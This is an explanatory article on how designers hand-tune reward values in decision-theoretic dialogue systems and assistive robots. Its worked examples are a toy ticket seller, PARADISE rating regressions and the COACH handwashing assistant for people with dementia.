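# Hand-tuned reward values in sequential decision systems where real-world data is too costly to collect

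## Reward functions, policies and models of the user

Hand tuning of reward values is a method for building automated systems that interact with people over a series of steps. A designer assigns a value to each outcome and a penalty to each action. A program then finds the behaviour that earns the highest total on average. The designer examines that behaviour, usually in simulation, changes the numbers where something seems wrong and runs the program again. The method suits telephone booking lines, assistive robots and devices that prompt people with dementia through a daily task, because data from real users is often too expensive to collect in quantity.

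Most of the numbers are judgements, though they look like measurements. To see what depends on them, the reader needs a few terms from the mathematics of step-by-step decisions, which one small example can introduce.

### A telephone ticket seller

*A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reviews a decade of research on telephone systems that converse with callers. Its example is a deliberately small system that sells tickets for travel between three cities, so a caller can want one of six journeys. The system can ask for the origin or the destination, ask the caller to confirm a city, or print a ticket. It receives a reward of +10 for printing the right ticket, −10 for printing the wrong one, and −1 for each question.

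The standard model of such a task, when the system can observe everything that matters, is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four parts: the states (the situations that can arise), the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier in the call. A designer meets that assumption by including the relevant history in the state. The ticket seller's state therefore includes whether each end of the journey is still unasked, filled in or confirmed, which makes nine combinations. Multiplying these by six journeys, 18 things the caller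 may just have said and the two values of a first-turn marker gives 1,944 states, even in this toy example.

A policy is a rule that gives the system's action in each situation. To compare policies one adds up rewards. Suppose the system asks for the origin, asks for the destination and prints the right ticket. The rewards are −1, −1 and +10, and their sum, the return, is 8. If the ticket is wrong, the return is −12. Most formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

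return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, the successful call is worth about 7.1 instead of 8. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum equals the expected total if the process had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. Read this way, 0.95 describes a caller who has a one in twenty chance of hanging up after each turn, with no added penalty. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, which is the average over all the ways a call can go.

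### What the system cannot see

The ticket-selling system cannot observe its state directly, because the state includes the journey the caller wants. It receives only the output of a speech recogniser, which by Williams's figures was wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time on non-trivial tasks. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles this by adding to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state.

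Since the true state is hidden, the policy works from a belief state, which is a list of probabilities, one for every state the system might be in. Bayes' rule updates the list after each turn. Suppose the system tracks only the destination, the three cities are equally likely at first, and the recogniser returns the right city 70 per cent of the time and each wrong one 15 per cent of the time. If the system asks for the destination and the recogniser returns "Boston", the belief in Boston rises from one third to 0.70. If the system asks again and the recogniser returns "Boston" again, the belief rises to about 0.92, assuming the two errors are independent. If the second result were "Austin" instead, Boston and Austin would each be at about 0.45. Conventional systems of the time accepted or rejected each recognition separately, so they could discard two results that agreed because each fell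 below the threshold.

The reward function gives no reward for information itself. Each question lowers the total reward by 1, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer sharpens the system's belief enough to offset that loss by making a wrong ticket less likely. Whether it does depends on how reliable the recogniser is, how callers tend to answer, and the reward values +10, −10 and −1.

### What the designer supplies

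The user model gives the assumed probability of each user response to each system action. In Williams's model for a ticket seller, callers never change journey during a call and sometimes volunteer more than the question asked for. Recorded calls can confirm or refute these assumptions, and Williams estimates that fitting such a model takes a few hundred conversations or fewer. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, report that builders nevertheless frequently wrote the probabilities by hand, often with good reason, since it is fairly safe to assume that someone who wants a Chinese restaurant will not ask for an Italian one. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, found a similar practice in work on robots that interact with people, where an expert typically specifies all or part of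 the model.

A user model can also be a simulated user, a program that plays the person. Recent simulated users are language models. *MIMESIS* (2026) treats the simulated user as a probability distribution over the person's next utterance, given the task and the conversation so far. It trains the simulated user partly on human conversations, then freezes it and uses it to train a second model.

Such simulators can behave very differently from real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 service tasks, then had 31 language-model simulators play the same customers. On an index from 0 to 100 for resemblance to real people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave their details all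 at once and seldom objected when the system made a mistake. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap in coding and writing conversations. Combining simulators with complementary habits partly closes it, as the mixture resembles real users more closely than either simulator alone.

The reward values, such as −10, are a different kind of input because they can't be found in recordings of calls. Designers can use logs to measure how often callers got the wrong ticket, and they can add up the refunds, but they still have to judge how much questioning a caller should put up with to avoid a mistake. Designers of similar systems make this judgment differently. A tourist-information system that Young and colleagues describe earned 20 for a successful conversation, minus the conversation's length, with no separate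 penalty for a wrong answer. Williams lists the choice of reward function among the field's open problems.

### From the two inputs to a policy

A planner takes the user model and the reward values as given and calculates. Value iteration, the method that Kaelbling and colleagues explain first, works backwards from the end. With one step left, the best action is simply the one with the highest immediate reward. With more steps left, the best action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it is likely to lead:

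Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Vₜ(s) is the best expected return from state s with t steps to go, and the sum is over all possible next states s′. R contains the designer's reward values, and P contains the user model. After enough iterations, the actions that attain the maximum stop changing, and they make up the policy. For a POMDP, the same recursion runs over belief states, which takes far more computation because the possible beliefs form a continuum. The planner that Williams applied to the ticket seller uses only a sample of 500 beliefs.

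In simulation the resulting policy earned a higher average return than an MDP policy that kept only a single guess at the caller's journey, and its lead grew as recognition got worse. The yardstick in that comparison was the return itself, computed from the same +10, −10 and −1, so the result cannot tell us whether callers would have ranked the two systems the same way. (Williams does cite separate trials with human subjects, in which optimised systems completed more tasks than hand-written ones.)

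A learning algorithm doesn't need a table of probabilities for the caller, but it does need conversations to learn from. In one version that Young and colleagues describe, the program computes the return from each point of a finished conversation onwards and adds it to a running average for the action it took there. In later conversations it mostly picks the action with the best average so far, but occasionally picks one at random so that the alternatives get a trial. Training took around 100,000 conversations, more than real callers would sit through, so the program talked to a simulated user instead. The method therefore still relies on a model of the user, now in the simulator, and on the reward function to score every conversation.

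Researchers now train language-model assistants in much the same way. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave an assistant vaguely worded programming and research tasks and let it question a simulated user. The assistant earned one reward for completing the task and another for respecting the user's preferences. It also earned +0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer, and lost 0.1 for each question that took medium effort and 0.5 for each that took high effort. The penalty thus varied with the user's effort, unlike the ticket seller's flat −1. Not all such work relies on a few fixed numbers. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from a single signal for task success to separate reward models for new layers of user behaviour, such as emotional responses.

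### Hand tuning and its neighbours

The policy depends on the reward values, so designers can adjust the policy by changing those values. In hand tuning, they choose values by judgement, inspect the resulting policy and change the values until it looks right. Williams describes this as ordinary practice, in which practitioners "try different values until optimization yields a reasonable dialog policy". They judge what is reasonable by the intended objective rather than by the reward function. The intended objective is what the designer or the people served want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down.

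A designer could instead write the policy's rules directly. At the time of Williams's review, commercial telephone systems ran on flow charts that fixed the system's next move at each point in the call. A large design filled about 100 pages and covered perhaps 1,000 situations, roughly the limit of what one person can keep in mind. Editing a box in a flow chart changes what happens at that box, whereas changing a reward from −10 to −20 may change what happens anywhere in the call, or nowhere, and the designer has to rerun the planner to find out. A designer can also combine the two approaches. For example, a bank can require by rule that its system verify a password before moving money, and leave the remaining choices to the optimiser.

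Designers can learn reward values from people's ratings or behaviour instead of setting them by judgement. Young and colleagues describe a framework called PARADISE, in which users rate their conversations and a regression finds the weights on success, length and other measured features that best predict the ratings. Those weights can then serve as the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning uses observed behaviour instead of ratings to estimate reward values under which that behaviour would have been optimal. Someone still has to decide which features to include and whose ratings or behaviour to use.

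Hand tuning also differs from adjusting an algorithm's settings. The number of sampled belief states and the share of random actions during training affect how quickly and how closely a program approaches the best policy, but not which policy is best. The reward values determine that, as does the discount factor, which is easy to mistake for a technical setting. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) considers one case in which the system decides how many clarifying questions to ask and receives its reward when the conversation ends. Discounting then keeps it from asking questions forever, as the −1 per question does in the ticket seller.

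If the ticket seller's user model overstated how often callers volunteer extra details, a few hundred recorded calls would expose the error. But if the −10 reward should have been −30, the recordings would look normal. The planner would still return a policy that is optimal for the rewards it was given, and the system would apply that policy to every caller. The question is how guessed reward values affect the system's behaviour and the people it deals with.

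## Why designers set the values by hand

Most designers of dialogue systems that learn have written the reward function themselves. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared the work of ten research groups and classed the rewards of eight as hand-coded. Most groups rewarded completed tasks, penalised long conversations and set the weights "in a fairly ad hoc manner". One of Frampton and Lemon's own systems, which collected search criteria from a caller, earned +100 for querying the database with every item confirmed and −75 for querying it otherwise. It lost 100 if the caller hung up, 50 if it passed the call to a human operator and 5 for every turn. Treating a hang-up as twice as bad as a transfer was a matter of judgement rather than measurement. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012), in *Reward Function Learning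 for Dialogue Management*, repeat another researcher's description of the reward function as "the most hand-crafted aspect" of the approach.

A system that learned from live users would need more conversations than anyone can collect, and it would subject those users to bad actions while it learned. Designers therefore train it on a model of the user. Recordings can supply that model because they show how people respond, but they don show how much the outcomes are worth. Experts may have a sense of the worth but struggle to put it into numbers. They can still tell a good policy from a bad one, so the designer guesses the values, computes a policy and lets the experts judge it.

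Designers lack data both on how callers respond and on how bad or good each outcome is. They want a simulator because learning from live callers is costly and risky. They guess reward values because of the second gap, since even with a perfect simulator of callers they would still have to decide how bad a wrong ticket is.

### The cost of learning from live users

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) report in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* that POMDP dialogue systems typically need about 100,000 training conversations under conventional learning algorithms. Earlier systems needed far fewer because they had less to learn. NJFun, a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, learned from 311 conversations with 54 people. It learned only which of two actions to take in each of 42 states, and its designers wrote the rest of the policy. Frampton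 and Lemon report that the share of completed tasks rose from 52 to 64 per cent, a gain at the edge of statistical significance.

Collecting enough data takes even longer for physical tasks. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues (2005) describe a system that prompts people through washing their hands. They had 21 hours of video covering 600 trials, or about two minutes a trial. If such a system needed 100,000 trials, collecting them would take 3,500 hours of observation.

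The figure of 100,000 depends on the algorithm, and Gašić and colleagues tried to lower it. Their program used a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar situations have similar values. One conversation therefore improves the estimates for many situations, and the model also measures how uncertain each estimate is. The program ran a telephone guide to restaurants and pubs in Cambridge for callers recruited online. It began by choosing actions at random and revised its policy after every call. After 680 calls, its callers reported success about as often as callers to a policy trained to convergence on a simulator. The whole trial took 24 days and gathered 2,960 calls from 252 people.

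For services of this type, the claim that live learning costs too much was already doubtful in 2011. Live learning replaced the user model, but the designers still set the trade-off between success and time by hand. They gave each call 20 if the caller pressed a key to say it had succeeded, and subtracted 1 for each turn.

### The risk to users

A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions that turn out to be bad. Frampton and Lemon argue that real users cannot be expected to tolerate a system that explores in every state, because many of the actions it tries will be unreasonable. Early in the Cambridge trial, a caller asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system gave the pub's phone number. When the caller later said goodbye, the system tried to confirm a request for a French restaurant. Under the purely random policy, callers got everything their task required in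 only 17.7 per cent of calls.

Designers can reduce the risk by writing rules that limit the permissible actions in each state, or by using the program's own uncertainty, as Gašić and colleagues did. Their program draws a random value for each action from that action's range of plausible values, then takes the action with the highest draw. An action with little data sometimes wins and gets a trial, while one with good evidence against it hardly ever does, but that evidence still has to come from calls that go badly for someone.

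A bad call wastes a few minutes of a paid caller's time, but a person with dementia may not recognise a wrong prompt as a mistake, and may follow it. Boger and colleagues add that people with moderate to severe dementia can't reasonably be expected to give explicit feedback, such as pressing a button, so a learning program would not even get the kind of feedback that the Cambridge callers gave. They computed their policy in advance and tested it with an actor playing the patient before any trial with patients. The objection to live exploration is hard to answer for users like these, and faster algorithms only reduce the number of people affected.

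### What recordings leave out

Boger and colleagues write that "while transition models can be constructed from data, rewards cannot". From their videos, they could count how often a person reached for the soap after one prompt and how often after two, and they used the videos to revise the response probabilities in some versions of the model. But such counts don't measure how bad it is for the person to be told twice, or how that compares with having a caregiver step in.

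More data doesn't necessarily help. In *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE*, Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) had 32,235 conversations between the public and Athena, a system that chats about films, comics and other topics through Amazon's Alexa devices. Users had rated every one of these conversations from 1 to 5, though only about a fifth of all users give a rating. The researchers used measured features such as topics, the length of users' replies and the number of complaints to predict conversation length and ratings. Their best models explained 86.5 per cent of the variance in length but only 13.6 per cent of the variance in ratings. Length and rating were only weakly correlated, at 0.134. Two sample conversations with students each lasted 41 exchanges, but one was rated 5 and the other 1.

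Walker and colleagues conclude that length may be the more reliable measure for training such systems automatically. Length is more predictable, but that does not make it the measure users care about. An extra exchange counted in Athena's favour because the contest it entered called for long conversations, whereas each extra question reduces the ticket seller's reward by 1. Designers can count the turns from a log in both cases, but they cannot tell from it even whether the weight on that count should be positive or negative.

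*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) gives a more formal version of the same split. It studies a learner that incurs a fixed penalty each time it observes a reward, but no penalty for seeing which state follows which action. One practical example is a clinical trial, where the rewards are patient outcomes and measuring them takes expensive medical tests. The best plan can be to learn how the world responds first, and then observe rewards only where they could change the policy. Observing the reward in a state that every policy must pass through, like the opening position in chess, is never worth the penalty.

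The model assumes that a true reward exists and that a large enough payment reveals it. This is true of some missing values, such as a test result that a clinic can pay for. Others are missing because nobody has yet decided how to trade one good against another, such as a person's independence against a caregiver's time, so there is no measurement to buy.

### What experts can judge

Boger and colleagues found that caregivers often have difficulty quantifying how much better complete success at handwashing is than partial success, or how large the penalty for a prompt should be, but that they often "recognize a good policy when they see it". Hand tuning relies on this ability. Instead of asking caregivers for numbers, the designer chooses the values and has caregivers judge the resulting behaviour.

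There is some evidence that caregivers can tell stronger guidance from weaker. Thirty professional caregivers watched videos of an actor being prompted, without knowing that a computer had chosen the prompts in some of them. They rated an experienced caregiver's prompting above the computed policy's on all five criteria. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) starts from a similar view, that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute scores.

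In the Cambridge calls, though, callers often misjudged whether the system had succeeded. Gašić and colleagues compared each caller's verdict with a check of whether the system had provided everything in the assigned task. When it had not, callers still reported success in 26 per cent of cases under the random policy, 57 per cent under the policy that was learning from them and 68 per cent under the policy from the simulator. Callers found failures harder to notice once a system behaved sensibly overall. They also marked as failures a fifth of the calls in which the random policy had provided everything.

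These callers were paid strangers who sometimes forgot what their task required, and a caregiver with decades of experience should do better. The pattern still matters for hand tuning, because designers stop when the behaviour looks right. Judging by eye is probably most reliable early on, when the policy does absurd things, and less reliable for the last few adjustments. Wrong judgements also do harm if a program learns from them. In simulation, giving the program an inaccurate reward 30 per cent of the time hurt learning more than errors of up to 50 per cent in what the system understood.

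### Values from users' ratings

If experts cannot state the values, perhaps a statistician can extract them from the verdicts of users. PARADISE, the framework that fits weights to satisfaction ratings, was one of the earliest attempts. It assumes that satisfaction rises with task success and falls with various costs:

satisfaction ≈ α × success − (w₁ × cost₁ + w₂ × cost₂ + …)

The regression first converts every measure to standard deviations from its mean, so that seconds and error rates are comparable.

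Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, used the fitted formula as a reward function. The system, ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. Seventy-three users held 219 conversations with it while it varied its strategies at random, and after each one they filled in a survey that gave a satisfaction score between 8 and 40. The regression produced

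performance = 0.27 × completion + 0.54 × recognition − 0.09 × interruptions + 0.15 × rejections

where completion is the user's own report and rejections are the share of turns in which the system declined to interpret what it had heard. The formula explained 39 per cent of the variance in satisfaction and did about as well on conversations that the regression had not used.

A program then learned the policy with the highest predicted performance. Six new users gave it an average rating of 31.7, compared with 27.5 during training, when the system picked its strategies at random. This test was small, and the training data contain a more interesting result. Users preferred the version in which the system led the conversation, rating it 28.9 against 25.0 for the version that let them lead, even though it took about three more system turns. They also reported completing the task slightly more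 often, in 87 per cent of conversations against 80. Under the Cambridge formula of 20 for success minus the number of turns, the version that users liked less would have scored higher, at about −5 against −7. Success would have to be worth about 43 turns for the formula to rank the versions as users did. A designer would be right to assume that extra turns lower ratings, but recognition errors mattered more, and only the ratings revealed this.

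PARADISE weakens the claim that data cannot supply values, but it needs a few hundred conversations, each followed by a survey, and the system has to vary its behaviour on live users while collecting them. The weights are also risky to use directly as rewards. The positive weight on rejections, for example, would reward the system for failing to understand. The recognition score already takes rejections into account, which may explain the sign, but a regression weight describes correlations in past conversations, and an optimiser will treat it as a reward to maximise.

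The formula is also limited in what it can represent. El Asri and colleagues relay the criticism that neither theory nor experiment supports its linear form, and note that a program cannot always compute whether the task succeeded. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), experiments showed that the framework could predict ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users. This matters if novices and regular users want different things, and Walker expected preferences to change with experience. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as still a common baseline, but says practitioners use it much less now that chatbots have grown too complex for it. The framework also still depends on judgement, because the satisfaction score adds up the survey answers and somebody decided how much clear speech counts relative to an easy task.

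El Asri and colleagues dropped the fixed formula and spread the ratings over the steps of a call. They had 740 calls to a French system that booked visits by a landline technician, each with a user's rating between −1 and 1. One of their algorithms estimates how good each stage of a call is from the ratings of the calls that passed through it, and rewards each move between stages by the change in that estimate. The other chooses a reward for every transition so that each call's rewards add up as closely as possible to its rating. After learning from 540 calls, the algorithms' predictions of the other 200 ratings were off by 0.31 and 0.29 on average.

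When the researchers replaced users' ratings with a score computed from logged features, the errors fell to 0.03 and 0.07, so the algorithms could evidently recover a value that depended on what the system recorded. Users' ratings also depended on things it did not record. Some callers had accepted a different appointment from the one they had planned and rated the call poorly, but the system recorded a booking and the learned reward function counted the call as good. In a follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2013) scored 600 simulated conversations with their own formula, which subtracted 3 for each item left empty and 0.015 for each turn. This was enough to test the algorithms, but it meant they were again learning from values set by hand.

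Su and colleagues addressed the difficulty of judging whether a conversation succeeded. In real use, the caller's goal is unknown, many callers hang up rather than answer a question, and some are too polite to complain. The researchers first trained a neural network to predict success from the course of a conversation. They used simulated conversations, in which the goal is known, and the network remained fairly accurate when they cut the training set from 18,000 conversations to 1,000.

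The second remedy learns from real callers but asks only some of them whether the call succeeded. A Gaussian process estimates the probability of success, and after a short initial phase the system asks only if that probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. It asked about 150 times in 850 calls. In the later calls of the trial, its users reported success 90.9 per cent of the time, against 87.1 per cent for a system that asked everyone and treated every answer as correct. It was better at identifying successes than failures. Among the calls where it relied on its own prediction, it identified only 52 per cent of those that users considered failures.

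This greatly reduces the data needed, but the estimator learns only whether the caller succeeded. The reward for success stayed at 20, and the reward for each turn stayed at −1. Of the approaches in this group, only those that fit a user's overall satisfaction learn anything about how to weigh success against extra turns, and they need a rating for each conversation they learn from. Su and colleagues concede that a reward built mainly on task success may be too simple for many commercial uses.

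### Values from experts' behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward values from recordings of an expert instead of from ratings. A planner can then use those values to compute a policy, including for situations the expert never met. Requiring the expert's behaviour to be optimal is not enough to determine the values, because if every reward is zero, all policies are equally good. A method therefore needs another criterion for choosing among the reward functions that fit.

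The idea challenges the claim that recordings contain no information about values. A handwashing video shows the caregiver's choices as well as the patient's responses. If an experienced caregiver regularly waits before repeating a prompt, her waiting suggests how she weighs an unnecessary prompt against a delay. Those 600 trials therefore held some evidence about values, provided that the caregiver had the right aims and pursued them well. But her choices may also have reflected time pressure, or things she noticed that a camera over the sink would miss.

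Dialogue researchers usually collect expert examples by having a hidden person stand in for the dialogue manager, reading the speech recogniser's faulty output and choosing each reply. Su and colleagues call this procedure costly and see no reason to suppose that the person acts optimally, especially when recognition is poor. For some decisions, there is no expert to imitate. The French booking system had to choose between a neutral, a calm and a dynamic voice, and El Asri and colleagues observe that no human could say with confidence which is best.

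Boger and colleagues proposed a compromise that asks less of the experts: have caregivers criticise the computed policies in detail, then re-engineer the reward function until the optimal policy agrees with the criticism. This is hand tuning with a more disciplined use of the judges. (Inverse reward design, a later relative, treats the designer's own reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted.)

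### The argument in 2026

A program can now practise on 100,000 conversations with callers simulated by a language model, and the Cambridge trial had already reduced live learning to a few hundred calls. A shortage of conversations is therefore no longer a strong reason for hand tuning in telephone and text services, though simulated customers are still easier to deal with than real ones. A shortage of data remains a reason in physical care. The handwashing system, for example, has to respond to how a person with dementia moves their hands, and a language model that simulates what the person might say doesn't supply that data.

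Systems can now explore in simulation, so fewer users encounter one that behaves at random. But they may encounter one whose policy suits simulated callers who never lose patience. In medicine, the case against learning by trial and error on patients is as strong as it was in 2005.

Simulation helps least with the missing reward values. In 2025, Sun and colleagues had a simulated user for their assistant but still set the penalties for burdensome questions as fixed numbers. A designer could ask the simulated user how satisfied it was and fit weights to the answers, as PARADISE does. But those answers would only be predictions of what people would say, and checking them would require ratings from people. Today's language models would probably predict the Athena ratings better than the models of 2021 did. But if a rating depends on something that never comes up in the conversation, such as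 the appointment a caller had planned, a better model still won't find it in the transcript.

Experts are no better than before at assigning a reward value to a prompt, so it still makes sense to have them judge the system's behaviour instead. Designers can now show them far more of that behaviour by simulating thousands of conversations for each setting of the values. But someone has to read those conversations and may miss failures, as the Cambridge callers did most when the policy was good.

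## How the values are tuned in practice: a handwashing assistant

COACH, which Boger and colleagues described in 2005, is a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. Its designers published their reward values and had outsiders judge the resulting policy. A later project recorded, to three decimal places, one adjustment to a similar system.

The system tracks where the person's hands are at the sink (at the tap, soap or towel, for example) and whether the water is running, and uses this to work out which steps the person has completed. It also counts the prompts it has given for the current step and how long it has waited. At any point it can stay silent, call a caregiver or give one of 18 prompts (six instructions, each at three levels of detail). The least detailed prompt might be "Use the soap", while the most detailed adds the person's name and the colour of the bottle.

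### The values of 2005

| Event | Reward value |
|---|---|
| Handwashing finished | +300 |
| A step reached for the first time | +3 |
| Least detailed prompt | −4 |
| Moderately detailed prompt | −5 |
| Most detailed prompt | −7 |
| Calling a caregiver | −1000 |

The designers wanted people to finish with as little help as possible. They penalized detailed prompts more heavily so that the system would normally start with a brief one and add detail only if the person did not respond. In a fuller 2006 journal report, where the least detailed prompt has a reward of −3, Boger, Hoey and colleagues note that this pattern also depends on the user model. If brief prompts almost never worked, the planner would skip them and start with a more detailed one.

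The system earns the +3 only the first time a person reaches a step. Otherwise it could collect points by guiding someone back to the soap and through the same steps again. The designers also hoped that this reward would make the system aim for partial progress when the person was unlikely to finish. It probably contributed little, because the reward for a new step is smaller than the penalty for even the mildest prompt, so the next step alone rarely justifies a prompt. The 300 points for finishing can justify one. Before discounting, a prompt that raises the chance of finishing by two percentage points adds 6 points to the expected reward. In one videotaped trial, an actor turned the water on and off without help but received five prompts for the other steps, including a second one to rinse after he had gone back to the soap. The penalties for those prompts totaled between 20 and 35 points.

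The designers set the reward for calling a caregiver at −1000 so that the system would never call one during their evaluation, which was to compare it with a human caregiver who had no one else to call. They assumed that a caregiver who steps in gets the task finished, so a call also earns the 300 for clean hands. The total is −700, and the computed policy never makes a call. Deleting the action from the model would have had the same effect, so the −1000 does not mean that the designers thought a call more than three times as bad as clean hands are good. For a system in real use, the journal report recommends a penalty smaller than 300. With a larger one, a call loses points overall, and the system does better to wait in silence forever, even beside a person who is completely stuck.

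The other values came from brief talks with caregivers, trials with patients of an earlier version of COACH that ran on hand-written rules, and examination of the policies that many versions of the model produced. According to the journal report, the designers kept changing the reward function until simulated trials looked right to them. One of them had also written the user model by hand, after spending a long time watching a professional caregiver guide ten people with dementia. If the system prompted too early in a simulated trial, the penalty for prompting could be too low, or that researcher could have overestimated how quickly people lose track of a step. Raising the penalty would stop the early prompts in either case.

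### What thirty caregivers thought of the policy

A researcher with long experience of dementia played the patient in 33 videotaped trials. In some, a professional caregiver prompted him as she saw fit. In the others, the computer chose the prompts and the same caregiver read them aloud from a monitor, so that viewers would hear the same voice. Another researcher typed in the position of the hands and the state of the tap so that vision system errors would not affect the test.

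In the blind test, thirty other professional caregivers watched these recordings and preferred the human prompter on all five criteria. Each watched six recordings, three of each kind, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the prompting identified the right next step, gave the right amount of detail, allowed enough time, was repeated a suitable number of times and guided the patient effectively overall. Margins as large as the human prompter's would almost never arise by chance.

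Boger and colleagues were encouraged by the individual ratings. Thirty caregivers compared the computed policy with a human expert on five criteria, making 150 comparisons, and the 2005 paper reports that the policy rated higher in 28 of them. According to the journal report, 17 of those 28 were ties and the policy scored higher in only 11. The designers had aimed to relieve caregivers rather than replace them, and an expert with over 30 years' experience is a hard standard. Still, on overall effectiveness, 28 of the 30 caregivers rated the policy below the expert and the other two rated them equal, though the policy had looked right to its designers.

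The caregivers' written comments, which covered both kinds of prompting, are more useful for tuning than the scores, though most are not about the reward values. Twenty-two caregivers commented on the wording of the prompts, which the designers had scripted in advance. Thirteen wanted the water off before the patient dried his hands, and seven wanted it on before he used the soap, because the tap gives a natural cue to the next step. This claim about the tap describes how people respond, so it belongs in the user model, and Boger and colleagues suggest making the correction there.

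Seventeen caregivers stressed that a patient needs enough time for each step. In response, a designer could increase the penalty for prompts, or change the user model so that a patient who hesitates is still likely to act without help. The designer cannot determine from the ratings which change is right.

Some complaints call for a new term in the reward function rather than a new number. In the 2005 version, the penalty for a prompt depended only on its level of detail, so a designer could not discourage repeated prompts without also discouraging first prompts. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes a later version of COACH, which Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues tried with six people with dementia. This version adds a penalty for prompting twice in a row and penalizes prompts more when the person seems aware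 of what they are doing.

### From 0.5 to 0.55

*Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2018) contains the most detailed record of a single adjustment. It describes a tool for people who know a care task but not the mathematics. The designer fills in database tables, the tool turns them into a POMDP, and a planner solves it. The designer can then try out the policy by typing in what the sensors would report. Coding an earlier handwashing model by hand had taken more than six months, whereas an engineer used the tool to enter a factory assembly task in about six hours.

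The designer in the case study, called SC, was an electrical engineer with no formal training in decision theory. He watched videos of people with dementia washing their hands and listed the steps and the mental abilities each step requires. He also entered how likely a person was to regain a missing ability with and without a prompt.

SC received three pieces of advice on the reward values. Finishing the task should earn 15, an arbitrary value the researchers had picked to set the scale for the others. An intermediate goal should earn less. Each prompt should carry a penalty, and the penalty should be larger for prompts that help a person recognise an object, because they are more intrusive. SC chose a reward of 3 for clean hands, a penalty of 1 for each of the two prompts about recognising the state of the tap, and a penalty of 0.5 for each of the other four.

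In simulation, the system then prompted the client once more to finish after he had already done so, which SC did not want. The simulator displays the expected return of every action, so SC could see how close the decision was. The final prompt had an expected return of 350.456, doing nothing had 350.349, and the other prompts ranged from 343.249 to 349.795. The system estimated a 0.93 probability that the task was complete, which SC thought was high enough for it to stay silent. He raised the penalty for the final prompt from 0.5 to 0.55 and had the planner solve the model again, after which the system did nothing in such situations.

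On the numbers SC had entered, the extra prompt was not absurd, as a rough reconstruction shows. Values near 350 cannot come from a single payment of 15. They make sense if the system collects 15 for a finished task and 3 for clean hands at every step for as long as both last, which comes to 360 with a discount factor of 0.95. Each step of delay in finishing then loses about 15. There was a 7 per cent chance that the client had not finished. If he had lost the ability to see that he should finish, the prompt raised his chance of regaining it from 0.4 to 0.95. The expected gain from prompting is therefore about

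0.07 × 0.55 × 15 ≈ 0.58

which is slightly more than the 0.5 that the prompt cost. The discount factor is an assumption and the sum ignores later steps, but the net gain of 0.08 is close to the reported difference of 0.107.

The same calculation shows that SC was adjusting how likely it must be that the client has not finished before a prompt is worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.5 per prompt, that threshold is about 6 per cent. With a penalty of 1, it would be about 12 per cent. Grześ and colleagues say a higher penalty makes the system wait for more evidence, which means that a client who really has stopped one step short also has to wait.

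### A change smaller than the gap

SC's adjustment should not have been enough, because the two actions differed in value by 0.107 and he added only 0.05 to the cost. If nothing else had changed, the final prompt's value would have dropped to 350.406, still above the value of doing nothing. Grześ and colleagues do not discuss this, so any explanation is inference.

Repeated prompting is one possible explanation. The system incurs the penalty every time it gives the prompt, so if prompting now made further prompts likely, the value of prompting would fall by more than 0.05. But doing nothing now can also lead to the same prompt later, which would lower the value of doing nothing too. For the gap to close, prompting now would have to lead to over two more uses of the prompt than doing nothing would, counting the present one. It is hard to see why a reminder would make further reminders so much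 more likely.

The planner is a more plausible cause. SC's tool wrote its models in the language of the SymbolicPerseus planner. Hoey and colleagues explain that this planner computes only an approximate policy. It collects a sample of belief states, updates them in random order, limits how many results it keeps and merges states whose values are nearly equal. Two runs on the same model can therefore produce slightly different values, and 0.107 is only about 0.03% of 350. Solving the model again may have shifted the values by more than the new cost did, in which case the unwanted prompt might have disappeared even if SC had left the cost at 0.5.

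SC may also have compared the two versions at different beliefs. A new policy can prompt differently earlier in the task, so the system might have reached the end with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.93. He could have tested these explanations by solving the original model several more times and comparing both versions at the same belief. Grześ and colleagues report no such test.

The model then ran live with COACH's camera and tracking software. SC, who had set the values and judged the simulations, also played the person with dementia. The system guided him through the task and told him when he had finished, then told him again after he left the basin. Grześ and colleagues call the second notice unnecessary and propose a slightly higher penalty for the final prompt, the same remedy as before.

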